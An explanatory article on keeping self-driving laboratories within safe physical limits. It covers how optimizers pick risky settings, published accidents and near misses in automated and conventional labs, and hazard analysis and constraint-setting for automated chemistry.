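# Keeping Self-Driving Laboratories Within Safe Physical Limits

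## How a self-driving laboratory works and how it can cause harm

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the results guide the next choice. The best-known examples come from chemistry and materials science, where the task is often to find the recipe or temperature that gives the most product. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, date the first published system that optimized a chemical reaction by itself to 1988. It used a robotic arm, a light-absorption instrument, and software that varied the reaction time and the amount of one reagent to raise the yield. Laboratories now run whole campaigns this way, some lasting weeks. A campaign is a series of experiments towards one goal under one set of limits.

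A self-driving laboratory contains furnaces, solvents, reactive powders and moving arms. The program that picks the next experiment usually searches only for a good result, so separate safeguards have to keep the search within safe physical limits.

### One cycle at A-Lab

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders by mixing solid ingredients and baking them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day campaign in which A-Lab tried to make 57 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five sets of starting powders, and a second model proposed a furnace temperature.

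*AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes scheduling software that turns a recipe into commands for laboratory machines. People and AI programs submit experiments as structured text through the same interface. The software checks the text's format and values, then breaks the experiment into tasks (dosing, heating, grinding, X-ray measurement) with a fixed order. Each task must reserve equipment before using it. The heating task reserves a furnace and the eight places inside it, then a robot arm to load the samples. It frees the arm while the furnace runs and reserves it again to unload. A device manager passes commands to the machines and blocks any task that has not reserved the machine it is trying to use. This stops two tasks from driving one arm at the same time, but the reservation system does not check whether the chemistry is sensible.

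The first station weighs the powders into a vial, adds ethanol and ten small zirconia balls, and spins the vial for nine minutes. The slurry then dries in a crucible at 80 °C. An arm on a rail loads up to eight crucibles into one of four box furnaces. The furnace heats slowly to 300 °C so that phosphate ingredients have time to react before they evaporate, then heats faster to the synthesis temperature and holds it for four hours. Once the samples have cooled to 100 °C, an arm takes them out. Another station grinds them, and an X-ray diffractometer scans each one for eight minutes. The resulting pattern depends on which crystals are present, and a neural network uses it to estimate how much of the powder is the target.

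If the target makes up half the sample or less, the cycle starts again with a new recipe. A-Lab's algorithm for this step, ARROWS3, combines computed reaction energies with a growing record of which pairs of solids have already reacted in the furnace, and it skips recipes whose outcome that record already implies. According to the corrected figures, A-Lab tested 353 recipes and made 36 of the 57 targets. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that outside researchers had questioned the data and the novelty of the materials. The corrected paper lists four of the original successes as inconclusive.

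### How software picks the next experiment

ARROWS3 relies on thermodynamics. Bayesian optimization is a more general method used across the field. It chooses each experiment using a statistical model that predicts results and their uncertainty. The model is most often a Gaussian process, which gives a mean and an uncertainty for every possible setting. The central assumption of a Gaussian process is that similar settings give similar results.

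An invented reaction shows the arithmetic. A small stirred vessel holds a mixture that gives off heat as it reacts. The software may set the temperature anywhere from 40 to 120 °C, and the goal is the highest yield. Two trials are done: 60 °C gave a yield of 40%, and 80 °C gave 60%. Before any trial the model assumed a yield of 50% everywhere, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. It also needs a rule for how alike the yields at two temperatures x and x′ should be:

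k(x, x′) = 20² · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2 · 30²))

The 30 is a length in degrees, and beyond it the resemblance fades quickly. With a measurement error σₙ of 2 points, the predicted mean and variance at an untried temperature x are

μ(x) = 50 + kₓᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹(y − 50)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹kₓ

Here y holds the two measured yields, K compares the tried temperatures with one another, kₓ compares them with x, and I is the identity matrix. The first term of the variance is its value before any data, and the second is the amount by which the trials reduce it. At 70 °C, between the two trials, the model predicts a yield of 50% with a standard deviation of about 2 points. At 100 °C it predicts 68.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. At 120 °C the mean falls to 63.2% and the standard deviation rises to 17.2 points.

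A common selection rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the mean and takes the setting with the highest total. With a multiple of two, 100 °C scores about 88 and 120 °C scores just over 97. The third experiment therefore runs at 120 °C, the top of the permitted range and 40 degrees above any temperature tried so far, even though the model predicts a higher yield at 100 °C. Suppose the mixture begins to decompose at 110 °C and releases heat and gas. The score has no term for this hazard, and a smooth curve through two yields would give no sign of it. Canty, Bennett and colleagues point out in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that physical property landscapes are rarely smooth, although many machine-learning models assume they are.

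The variance formula does not include yields, so as long as the similarity rule stays fixed, uncertainty depends on the conditions tested, not the results. A trial that nearly boiled over reduces uncertainty exactly as much as an uneventful one under the same conditions.

Bayesian optimization tends to select settings at the edges of the range because uncertainty stays higher there. A setting at the edge has tried neighbours on only one side, while one in the middle has them on all sides. Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations*, treated this as a waste of experiments. Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026), in *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, measured it on a synthetic problem with three settings. The corners made up 2.5% of the space but received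 60% of the first five trials after the starting set, while the interior made up 35% and received 2%. These trials gave uncertainty a heavy weight, a multiple of four. At a multiple of one, the difference between the exploration rules they compared nearly vanished, so the bias depends on tuning. But in a chemistry laboratory a corner can be a poor place to begin, because it can mean the hottest, most concentrated and longest reaction available.

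A laboratory can avoid some of this by not letting the optimizer control the dangerous setting. A-Lab's newer platform works inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used a Gaussian process late in a campaign on that platform to score 5,000 random compositions for a battery material. The score added one standard deviation to the predicted quality and subtracted a penalty for each extra element. The optimizer did not control temperature, which was set by rule of thumb at three-quarters of the ingredients' average melting point.

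### Levels of autonomy

Tobias and Wahab set out a five-level scale, which its designers adapted from the one for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system does by itself | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single tasks, such as dispensing liquid | Liquid-handling robots |
| 2 | Some intellectual work, such as drafting a protocol | Aquarium, a workflow planner |
| 3 | Rounds of experiment and analysis, with people handling anomalies | A mobile robot chemist that ran 688 experiments in eight days |
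| 4 | Protocols, experiments, analysis and revision of hypotheses | Adam (yeast genetics), Eve (malaria drugs), A-Lab |
| 5 | The whole scientific method, given only a goal | None by mid-2025 |

A laboratory counts as self-driving from Level 3. Tobias and Wahab also describe a second scale, which grades hardware and software separately. It is more useful for safety because it takes into account who defines the search space. A person who sets the range at 40 to 120 °C limits the temperatures the computer can choose, even if those limits are badly chosen. At the top software grade, the computer sets the limits too.

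Laboratories in 2026 vary widely on these scales. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026), in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, find that most laboratory robots still follow scripts, with little perception and little ability to handle errors. One of their cases, RoboChem, tunes light-driven reactions with Bayesian optimization and has no robot arm, only pumps and tubing in fixed positions. At the other end are language-model agents, AI systems built on large language models that plan and act through tools. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes one such system. Another is used in A-Lab's glovebox, where agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed 263 of the 352 samples in a campaign in late 2025. One of those agents could set the furnace temperature, and it raised the temperature from 500 to 550 °C for one promising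 compound to complete the reaction. People still chose the family of compounds and the stock of ingredients, and they sealed the X-ray samples by hand. Software in these laboratories has advanced faster than the robots' ability to see and handle things.

### Kinds of harm

Runaway heating is the harm most directly tied to the choice of settings. A reaction that gives off heat speeds up as it warms and so gives off heat faster, while heat loss through the vessel wall grows much more slowly. Past a certain temperature, the mixture heats itself, and switching off the heater may no longer help. This can cause a fire, a burst vessel or a cloud of toxic gas. In the invented reaction, a single trial at 120 °C could start runaway heating.

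Other accidents happen during handling and don't involve the optimizer. *PREVENT* (2025), a study of mobile robots in chemistry laboratories, lists spills, broken glass and dropped vials, any of which can lead to poisoning, fire or explosion if left unattended. The laser and force sensors on such robots can miss a small vial or a puddle on the floor. The robots also carry lithium-ion batteries, which can explode in a fire. *Chemist Eye* (2025) adds collisions between robots and people, and notes that the fire-detection systems in these laboratories cannot control the mobile robots, so a robot can continue on its route while an alarm sounds.

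Some harms fall on the laboratory alone. In A-Lab's glovebox, too much heat makes halide salts evaporate, and the vapour poisons the purifier that keeps the atmosphere clean. Fei and colleagues (2026) therefore cap any temperature an agent proposes at 200 °C above the rule-of-thumb value. Data can also go bad without any visible damage. The same team had to correct the conductivity values of 13 samples after finding faults in the analysis. Such errors matter more in a closed loop, where one false observation can distort later decisions, as *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns. Bad data can also become a physical hazard. For example, a sensor that reads ten degrees low causes the model to underestimate how hot its settings are.

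Self-driving laboratories typically handle small amounts of material, and Tobias and Wahab expect this to limit the scale of most incidents. A small chemical sample holds little energy and has a large surface area for its volume, so it sheds heat quickly. However, the total amount of material in the room can be much larger. A-Lab's dosing bottles hold 50 to 100 grams of powder each, and on one day in February 2024 its queue took in 149 samples. In biology, small quantities don't limit the harm in the same way, because an escaped pathogen can multiply and even a small culture can cause a large outbreak.

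### With nobody at the bench

In an ordinary laboratory, the person who planned the experiment is often close enough to smell solvent or hear a stirrer stall. When nobody is in the room, nobody can be injured there, but nobody is present to notice a problem either. At A-Lab, a fault at night halts the work and alerts a sleeping graduate student, who can check only the cameras and logs. Sisson says A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, so a software mistake can repeat many times before anyone looks. Tobias and Wahab argue that timely intervention is less likely in cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, because someone who understands the experiment can rarely watch it.

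The same authors nonetheless think that self-driving laboratories could make research substantially safer, because people get tired and lose attention, but they give no accident rates to support this. They also propose that the software should look up the hazards of every chemical it plans to use, and concede that the field has paid little attention to this. The evidence for enclosures is stronger. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) credits sealed liquid handlers and interlocks, protective devices that stop equipment when a limit is reached, with reducing exposure to dangerous substances. But people still set up the machines, supervise them and step in often. At A-Lab, for example, someone takes the used nickel crucibles out of the glovebox, rinses them and scrubs off the residue. *Chemist Eye* notes that some of the people around these machines are engineers or computer scientists without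 a chemist's safety background.

Past experience is a weak guide to these dangers because developers have often chosen low-hazard chemistry. The 2023 A-Lab campaign excluded radioactive elements, mercury and arsenic, and kept to compounds that are stable in air. Canty and colleagues say that technical constraints or caution about risk limit demonstrations in general. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) calls for making safety a priority as these laboratories take on a wider range of chemical processes, where accidents could range from near misses to catastrophic failures. A-Lab has already expanded from oxides and phosphates heated in open air to chlorides that must be kept away from air.

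## Accidents and near misses in automated laboratories

Few laboratories have published accounts of problems with their automated equipment. These accounts describe broken equipment, spilled samples and stopped runs, and they appear to include no serious injuries. Conventional laboratories have had far worse accidents, some involving the same kinds of heaters, gases and stored chemicals that automated laboratories use.

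### Crashes at the Hein Lab

The most detailed accounts come from the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, where robot arms carry vials between devices that dose, heat and stir chemicals. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024), in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, report that the glass door of a powder-dosing device has broken more than once because the programmer forgot to include the software command that opens it. They also describe a collision that another missing command could cause, though they don't say it has happened. If the program never tells the arm to collect a finished vial from the dosing device, the arm brings in the next vial and the two collide. One researcher in the laboratory recalled driving a robot arm into nearby equipment.

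Such mistakes are more likely in a research laboratory than in a factory because researchers keep changing their programs. At the Hein Lab, students with no experience of controlling hardware can write an experiment in a few dozen lines of Python. The devices offer only partial protection. A hot plate can reject a temperature setting above its limit, but a robot arm's built-in software has no information about whether another device's door is open.

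*Arming IDS Researchers with a Robotic Arm Dataset* presents 128,785 commands that Gujarati, Wattoo and colleagues (2022) recorded at the same laboratory over three months. The dataset was meant to help software learn what normal commands look like so that it could recognize hackers. The researchers supervised 25 runs. A person moved an arm with a joystick in 12, and the other 13 were automated experiments, most of which added solvent to a solid until a camera showed that the solid had dissolved. Three of the 13 had crashes. The dosing device's door collided with an arm in two, and an arm hit a syringe pump in the third.

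Three crashes in 13 runs is a high proportion, but the researchers did not choose the runs at random, so it can't be taken as the laboratory's crash rate. Even if the sample had been random, three crashes in 13 runs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 54%, at 95% confidence. Nobody supervised the other runs in those three months, and the dataset labels them all "unknown procedure", so it would not show whether an arm crashed during one of them.

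The command log only partly makes up for this. Two runs of one procedure stopped about a tenth of the way through, one because the door had hit the arm and the other because a researcher had chosen the wrong gripper configuration. Their logs had a similarity score above 0.9 out of 1. The crash into the syringe pump happened so late that its log looked like that of a normal run. Gujarati and colleagues also built a statistical model of which commands tend to follow one another. The best version flagged all three crashes but also 4 of the 22 harmless runs.

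Wattoo and colleagues later deliberately caused failures with cheaper arms and mock devices, some made of cardboard. They asked a collaborator to edit experiment programs as a careless beginner might. One edit changed a height from 0.10 to 0.08, and the arm smashed the vial it was holding into the platform. The team ranked 16 such edits by the damage they could do in a real laboratory. Three would waste chemicals, one would break glassware, six would damage cheap objects or the surroundings, and six would break expensive equipment. Their ranking has no level for injury, although the laboratory's researchers had stressed the need to keep arms from hitting people.

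### Stopped runs and unverifiable incidents

According to Sisson, the faults that halt work overnight at A-Lab include jammed racks, spilled samples and ingredients running out. A spilled sample can be a safety problem, depending on the powder and where it lands. A jam may cause only a delay, unless a sample is stuck somewhere hot.

Some reports describe more dangerous events but leave out the details needed to check them. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safety software in self-driving laboratories, lists four kinds of incident as documented:

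- reactions that overheated under conditions an AI system had recommended
- collisions between robots and other objects
- mix-ups of materials that brought incompatible chemicals together
- departures from protocol that weakened the containment of biological experiments

The overheated reactions would be more serious than anything reported from the Hein Lab or A-Lab. But the list gives no laboratory, date or source for any incident, so readers can't find out how hot the reactions became or whether they hurt anyone.

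*Safe-SDL* also describes a near miss, an event that could have caused injury or serious damage but did not. An AI planner ordered a machine to add all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicted that the temperature would jump to 300 °C, and the safety software rejected the command. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, slowly enough for the cooling system to keep up. A safety engineer would want to study such an event, but the account names no laboratory, reaction or date.

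In another case from the same paper, an AI-directed synthesis made the intended product along with an unwanted molecule of the same mass. The instrument that checked the product measured mass, so it could not distinguish the two. The system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was in danger, but a system that misidentifies the contents of its flask could heat or mix something hazardous.

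### Simulated failures

Because real failures are rare in the literature, researchers simulate them. *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 20,000 simulated robot runs, both successful and failed, across more than 70 laboratory tasks. It sorts the failures into five categories, subdivided into 11 types.

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Perception | The robot misjudges where an object is, for example because glass is transparent or a liquid reflects light |
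| Grasping | An object slips because it is wet or the grip is too weak |
| Motion | A movement stops before it is complete |
| Logic | The robot skips a step or does steps in the wrong order |
| Safety | The robot handles something improperly or breaks protocol, for example by making a hazardous mixture |

Wang and colleagues simulated all of these failures because collecting real ones is expensive and dangerous. The software produces each failure by altering a successful run. It can shift an arm's target position, make a gripper fail, change an object's friction or weight, remove a step, or substitute the wrong chemical. A benchmark built on the collection tests how well AI models find each failure and rate it as minor, recoverable, critical or catastrophic.

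The collection is useful for training software to recognize failures. A model trained to detect failed runs was 91% accurate on laboratory scenes like those in its training data. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since replaced, was 52% accurate, about the same as guessing. But the collection can't show which failures are common, because its designers decided how many of each to generate. It also focuses on robot errors. The broken doors at the Hein Lab fit its logic category because the program skipped a step, but none of its five categories covers a reaction that overheats after the robot has done everything correctly.

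In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) also caused faults deliberately, to test whether people could fix problems by controlling a robot arm from a distance. They interrupted one vial transfer halfway, removed a vial holder before another, and made the arm drop a vial in a third. They describe dropped objects as rare but serious, without giving a count.

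### What conventional accidents show about automated ones

Accidents in conventional laboratories are better documented, and several of them could happen just as easily with a computer choosing the experiments. Automation would make others less likely. *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) describes the 2008 accident that killed Sheri Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles. Sangji was drawing up a liquid that ignites in air when the syringe came apart, and the liquid set her sweater on fire. A pump in a sealed, air-free box could transfer the liquid with nobody in reach.

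Automation would not by itself have prevented the explosion at Texas Tech University in 2010. A graduate student made about 100 times as much of an explosive compound as the laboratory informally allowed, and it detonated. The student lost three fingers and suffered burns and permanent eye damage. Buntz reports that the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, found that the laboratory had no written policy on how much researchers could make. The research group had already had two near misses, neither of which the university had formally documented. In one, the student who was later injured saw someone mistakenly scale up a batch to 30 grams.

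An informal limit offers no protection when software chooses the quantity, because the software can apply only the limits that someone has entered. Larger quantities are also dangerous in non-explosive reactions. If a vessel keeps its shape while its volume grows 100-fold, the reaction can produce 100 times as much heat, but the wall area grows only by a factor of 100^(2/3), or about 22. Each gram then has roughly a fifth as much wall to lose heat through. A temperature that was safe in a small vial may therefore cause runaway heating in a large flask.

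At the University of Hawaii in 2016, postdoctoral researcher Thea Ekins-Coward lost an arm when a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded. She had followed the same procedure for six months without trouble. Buntz reports that the laboratory had not followed the manufacturer's recommendation to ground the tank and did not require gloves that would have prevented a static discharge. A spark could have set off the gas at any time in those six months, but an algorithm that learned what was safe only from past results would have had six months of successes as its data.

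The University of Delaware's *Incident Involving Unattended Reaction* describes an overnight explosion. Here too, the researcher had reportedly run the reaction successfully before in the same apparatus, but the university later concluded that it needed a high-pressure vessel. Solvent stored in the same fume hood fed the fire, and the sprinklers flooded the area for about two and a half hours. Automated laboratories face a similar risk because they keep supplies close to the robots and their lithium batteries.

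Heating accidents can happen even when the requested temperature is safe. The University of Chicago's *Two Hot Plate Incidents* describes two cases from the summer of 2017 involving hot plates that controlled their heating with temperature probes. In July, two identical plates stood side by side, and someone put the wrong plate's probe into an oil bath. The plate under the bath was set to 120 °C, but its own probe was not in the oil, so it kept heating after the oil had passed that temperature. The cap of a pressure vessel burst, and the escaping vapour caught fire. The researcher who had set up the reaction was at a meeting, but a colleague put out the fire and nobody was hurt.

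In August, another Chicago laboratory put a hot plate's temperature probe in a small vial of oil and buried the vial in a sand bath. The researcher set the plate to 80 °C. The oil warmed more slowly than the sand, so by the time the probe read 80 °C, the sand was at about 140 °C. The hot sand kept heating four reaction vials until their rubber stoppers popped off. When the researcher returned, the plate showed more than 110 °C.

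The same setup would be dangerous for the hypothetical reaction from the previous section, whose mixture begins to decompose at 110 °C. Even if the optimizer requested 80 °C, a setting it had already tried without trouble, the mixture could get hot enough to decompose. Checking only the requested temperature would not reveal the danger.

Other failures cause damage because nobody notices them. At the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, a system for topping up liquid nitrogen failed over Christmas 2023. Nobody found out for five days, and about 47,100 frozen samples were lost, according to Buntz. Damage can also occur when people turn off alarms. At Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York, a janitor silenced an annoying alarm by switching off a circuit breaker, which destroyed 25 years of cell research. People who work in self-driving laboratories are also tempted to turn off warning systems.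 Staff at the Berlinguette Lab, also at the University of British Columbia, told Wattoo and colleagues that they had stopped using safety sensors because of the risk of frequent false alarms and malfunctions.

### Why there is no accident rate

An accident rate for self-driving laboratories cannot be calculated, because there is no count of accidents, no measure of how much work the laboratories did, and no agreed definition of an accident.

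There appears to be no public register of accidents in automated laboratories. Most of what is known comes from research papers on other subjects, such as hacking or remote control. Wattoo and colleagues found no quantitative safety data on self-driving laboratories to compare with their own results. University safety offices publish accident reports, but these may not mention automation. For example, one recent entry on a list kept by the University of California, Santa Barbara, is titled "Acetone bottle broke 2021", which doesn't indicate whether a person or a robot dropped the bottle.

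No one publishes the total operating hours of self-driving laboratories. *Safe-SDL* proposes measuring incidents per operating hour, grouped by severity. This would be a good start, but laboratories should also report the number of experiments, because a faster laboratory can have more incidents per hour even if each experiment is just as safe. For example, if one experiment in 1,000 causes an incident, whether a person or a robot does it, a laboratory that works 100 times as fast as a person would have 100 times as many incidents per hour.

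Definitions of a near miss also differ. UCSB's *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting* defines it as any incident that could escalate into an accident, and its examples include equipment failures, breaches of safety policy and minor injuries. *Cases of near misses in chemical laboratories of universities and their countermeasures* (Akitsu and Nakane, 2024) defines it as an unexpected, dangerous or problematic situation that arises suddenly during daily work. A jammed rack at A-Lab would probably count under both definitions, but it might not under a stricter one that covers only events that could have caused injury or serious damage. A small burn would be a near miss at UCSB and an accident elsewhere. Two laboratories with identical events could therefore report very different numbers of near misses.

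The lack of reported serious injuries is weak evidence that none has happened. An injury might appear only in a university's internal files or an insurance claim, and companies have little reason to publish theirs. People also leave near misses out of the record, as the Texas Tech case shows. Robots add to the problem because they can fail without detecting it. According to *PREVENT*, a robot may not detect a missing object or a misplaced vial in the rack it is gripping. Self-driving laboratories are also still few, and many have worked with fairly safe chemicals, so they could have gone without a serious injury so far even if their methods would be dangerous in wider use.

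### What a near-miss report should record

UCSB lets people report near misses anonymously and promises not to punish them. This matters in a self-driving laboratory, where the cause may be a line of code that a student forgot. UCSB also points to a database of laboratory-acquired infections, whose entries are a good model for the contents of a report. They cover the organism, the equipment, the protection in place, how the exposure happened and what might have prevented it.

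A self-driving laboratory would need to add details about its software and sensors. Suppose someone repeats the invented reaction at 80 °C with the probe badly placed, as in the second Chicago incident, and the mixture reaches 112 °C before a researcher cuts the power. A useful report might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Materials and hazard | Mixture that gives off heat and begins to decompose at 110 °C, with the amount used |
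| Who or what chose the setting | The optimizer, with its software version |
| Requested setting and limits | 80 °C, within a permitted range of 40 to 120 °C |
| Measured conditions | 80 °C at the control probe, 112 °C in the mixture |
| Detection | Nobody in the room; a researcher noticed gas bubbles on a camera after 12 minutes |
| What stopped it | The researcher cut the power; no automatic device responded |
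| Likely outcome otherwise | Runaway heating and a burst vessel |
| Amount of work so far | Third experiment of the campaign, with total operating hours |
| Correction | Second probe placed directly in the mixture |

The row on what stopped the event needs particular care. If an automatic cutoff had switched off the heater, the report would be evidence that the cutoff worked, but in this example the event was stopped because someone happened to look at a camera. The row on measured conditions needs a reading from a second sensor, because the control probe would have read 80 °C, as in a normal experiment.

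The laboratory's computers could supply much of this information. *Safe-SDL* recommends keeping a complete log that connects each event to the decisions that led to it. But the two interrupted runs at the Hein Lab had nearly identical command logs, and a person had to record that a door had hit the arm in only one of them.

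## Turning hazards into limits a machine can check

A chemist who hears "don't let it overheat" knows roughly what to watch for. Software needs a number to compare with a measurement or a prediction. To get that number, a laboratory can work through five steps:

1. List the hazards.
2. Trace each hazard to a physical quantity, such as a temperature, a pressure or a distance.
3. Find a sensor that measures the quantity, or a calculation that predicts it.
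4. Set a limit, with a margin for error.
5. Decide what the equipment must do when the quantity crosses the limit.

In December 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories, a chemical manufacturer in Florida, exploded while making a gasoline additive, killing four people and injuring 32. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) concluded in 2009 that the company had not recognized that the reaction could run away.

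### Listing the hazards

Chemical companies often use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through a plant piece by piece and asks what would happen if each quantity were higher or lower than intended, reversed, or absent. One of T2's design consultants recommended a HAZOP, but the CSB found no evidence that T2 did one.

Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022) say in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* that HAZOP is a poor fit for research laboratories. It can take several hundred hours of meetings and technicians' time, and researchers change their reagents and conditions so often that it's unclear when the team should meet again. The problem is worse in a self-driving laboratory, which may change the recipe every hour. The practical answer is to analyse the whole range of recipes before a campaign starts, and to repeat the analysis whenever someone adds a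 chemical or a machine.

Another method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), focuses on commands, which makes it easier to apply to equipment that software controls. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. For the invented reaction from the earlier sections, one hazard is that the mixture gets hot enough to boil or decompose. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the mixture must stay below those temperatures. The analyst then maps which part of the system commands which, and what feedback each part receives.

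Each command gets one row in a table, with a column for each way it could cause a hazard. This is the row for adding reagent to the vessel:

| Command | Not given | Given | Given too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add reagent | No hazard, because nothing reacts | The optimizer orders a concentration that would overheat the mixture if cooling failed | The pump adds reagent before the stirrer starts, so it collects in one place and reacts suddenly once stirring begins | The pump keeps adding reagent after cooling has failed |

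Each hazardous entry becomes a constraint. The last one, for example, becomes a rule that the pump must stop when cooling fails. The analyst then looks for reasons the system might break the rule. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists missing feedback, inaccurate measurements, delays and a controller with a wrong model of the process. Here, the pump's controller might receive no signal from the cooling system.

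The hazards in the "given" column can occur even when every part works correctly. The pump can deliver the amount the optimizer set, and the thermometer can be accurate, while the recipe itself is dangerous. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives finding such hazards as the main advantage of STPA over older methods, which engineers designed to find broken components. The handbook calls STPA's four categories of unsafe command provably complete. But somebody still has to think of the stirrer, so filling in every column doesn't guarantee that every hazard has been found.

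### Calculating how hot the mixture could get

To fill in the missing number for the "given" column, suppose the software now chooses the concentration of the reagent as well as the temperature. The reaction releases 100 kJ of heat per mole of reagent. The solvent has a density of 1 kg per litre, and heating 1 kg of it by 1 K takes 2 kJ. (A kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius.) If cooling fails and no heat escapes, complete reaction raises the temperature by

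ΔT = (ΔH · c) / (ρ · cₚ) = (100 · c) / (1 · 2) = 50c

Here ΔH is the heat released per mole, c is the concentration in moles per litre, ρ is the density and cₚ is the heat capacity. Engineers call ΔT the adiabatic temperature rise. At 1 mol/L, ΔT is 50 K, the same as in the typical case in *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a guide from ESCIS, a safety commission of the Swiss chemical industry.

The peak temperature is the starting temperature plus this rise. The solvent boils at 111 °C. In a closed vessel, boiling solvent builds up pressure, and ESCIS notes that the destructive force of a runaway reaction comes from the sudden release of pressure. A margin of 10 K puts the limit on peak temperature at 101 °C. A reaction that starts at 60 °C can therefore heat up by at most 41 K, so the highest safe concentration is 41/50, or 0.82 mol/L.

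At 2 mol/L, the same reaction would heat up toward 160 °C, even with the temperature still set to 60 °C. Decomposition, which begins at 110 °C, would add heat and could push the temperature even higher.

This calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it ignores heat loss, so a recipe that fails it might still run in a small vial without trouble. But a few successful trials in a small vessel don't justify relaxing the limit for a larger one. At T2, one of the owners ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor without needing cooling, but the 2,450-gallon (about 9,300-litre) production reactor needed it. T2 later increased the batch size by a third, and the CSB found no record of any new analysis. A laboratory that relaxes the limit for a small vessel should record the vessel and the volume as part of the limit.

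### Why a range for each setting is not enough

Many laboratories would protect this reaction by giving the software a minimum and a maximum for each setting. Suppose the permitted ranges are 40 to 100 °C for the starting temperature and 0 to 1.2 mol/L for the concentration. Every value is safe in some combination. A concentration of 1.2 mol/L is safe at 40 °C, where the peak would be 100 °C, and a starting temperature of 100 °C is safe for an extremely dilute mixture. But a 1.2 mol/L mixture starting at 100 °C would heat toward 160 °C. Nearly half of the combinations inside these ranges break the limit, and the worst are in a corner, where Bayesian optimization tends to sample early.

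The laboratory could shrink the ranges until every combination is safe. The largest box that works runs from 40 to 70.5 °C and from 0 to 0.61 mol/L, but it excludes half of the safe combinations that start at 40 °C or above. Some of those might give the best yield. It is better to limit the combination directly:

T₀ + 50c ≤ 101

T₀ is the starting temperature in °C. The highest safe concentration is 1.22 mol/L at 40 °C, 0.82 at 60 °C and 0.42 at 80 °C. Above 101 °C no concentration is safe, so the original range of 40 to 120 °C was too wide. If the two earlier trials at 60 and 80 °C used 0.4 mol/L, both were within the limit and could have peaked at 80 and 100 °C. The third trial, at 120 °C, would exceed the limit at any concentration.

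A real laboratory has many such limits. The safe region is the set of settings that meet every inequality at once:

S = {x : gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

Here x is the full list of settings, and each gᵢ is one constraint. For the invented reaction, g₁ is the peak temperature minus 101 °C. The true peak temperature determines the safe region, so an error in the formula can make the software accept unsafe settings or reject safe ones.

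*Safe-SDL* uses the same form for other constraints, including equipment limits, chemicals that must not come into contact, areas robots must not enter, and steps that must happen in a fixed order. Yes-or-no rules can also take this form. For example, the software can count the incompatible pairs of chemicals in a recipe and require the count to be zero.

### Choosing a margin

A plausible error in the heat capacity could use up the whole 10 K margin, which has to cover every other error in the calculation too. ESCIS gives heat capacities of 1.6 to 2.0 kJ/(kg K) for organic substances, and the example uses 2.0. If the true value is 1.6, each mole per litre heats the mixture by 62.5 K instead of 50 K. At 0.82 mol/L, the peak would then be about 111 °C, the boiling point. A pump that delivered 5% too much reagent would add more than 2 K. The laboratory should measure the heat capacity, or assume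 the lower value and reduce the limit to about 0.65 mol/L.

The margin below the decomposition temperature is only 9 K. A laboratory that wanted a 10 K margin there as well would set the limit at 100 °C, or 0.80 mol/L. Decomposition also has no sharp starting point. ESCIS gives a rule of thumb that reactions go two to three times as fast for every 10 K of heating, so at 100 °C the mixture would still decompose a third to a half as fast as at 110 °C. That might not matter in a ten-minute trial, but it could in a vessel that stays hot overnight. Prach and Zhao, in *Review on hazard classification methodology*, describe a measure that accounts for time: the temperature at which decomposition would take 24 hours to reach its fastest rate if no heat escaped.

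Industrial margins can be far wider than 10 K. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* applies a 100-degree safety window to the T2 process, which would have capped it at about 100 °C. T2 regularly ran it at up to about 190 °C. The same window would cap the invented reaction at 10 °C, ruling it out. A wide window makes sense when the only evidence is a quick test of where decomposition starts. Better measurements can justify a narrower one, but a laboratory would need good data to defend a margin as small as 10 K.

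### Limits known beforehand and limits learned by experiment

Researchers can set some limits before the campaign begins by looking up the solvent's boiling point and measuring the reaction's heat. The software can then reject a recipe that violates them without running it, and some optimization packages accept such limits directly. Other limits are unknown until someone tries the experiment. These may include the concentration at which a new product will form a solid and block a tube. The algorithms in the next section learn such limits from the campaign's results.

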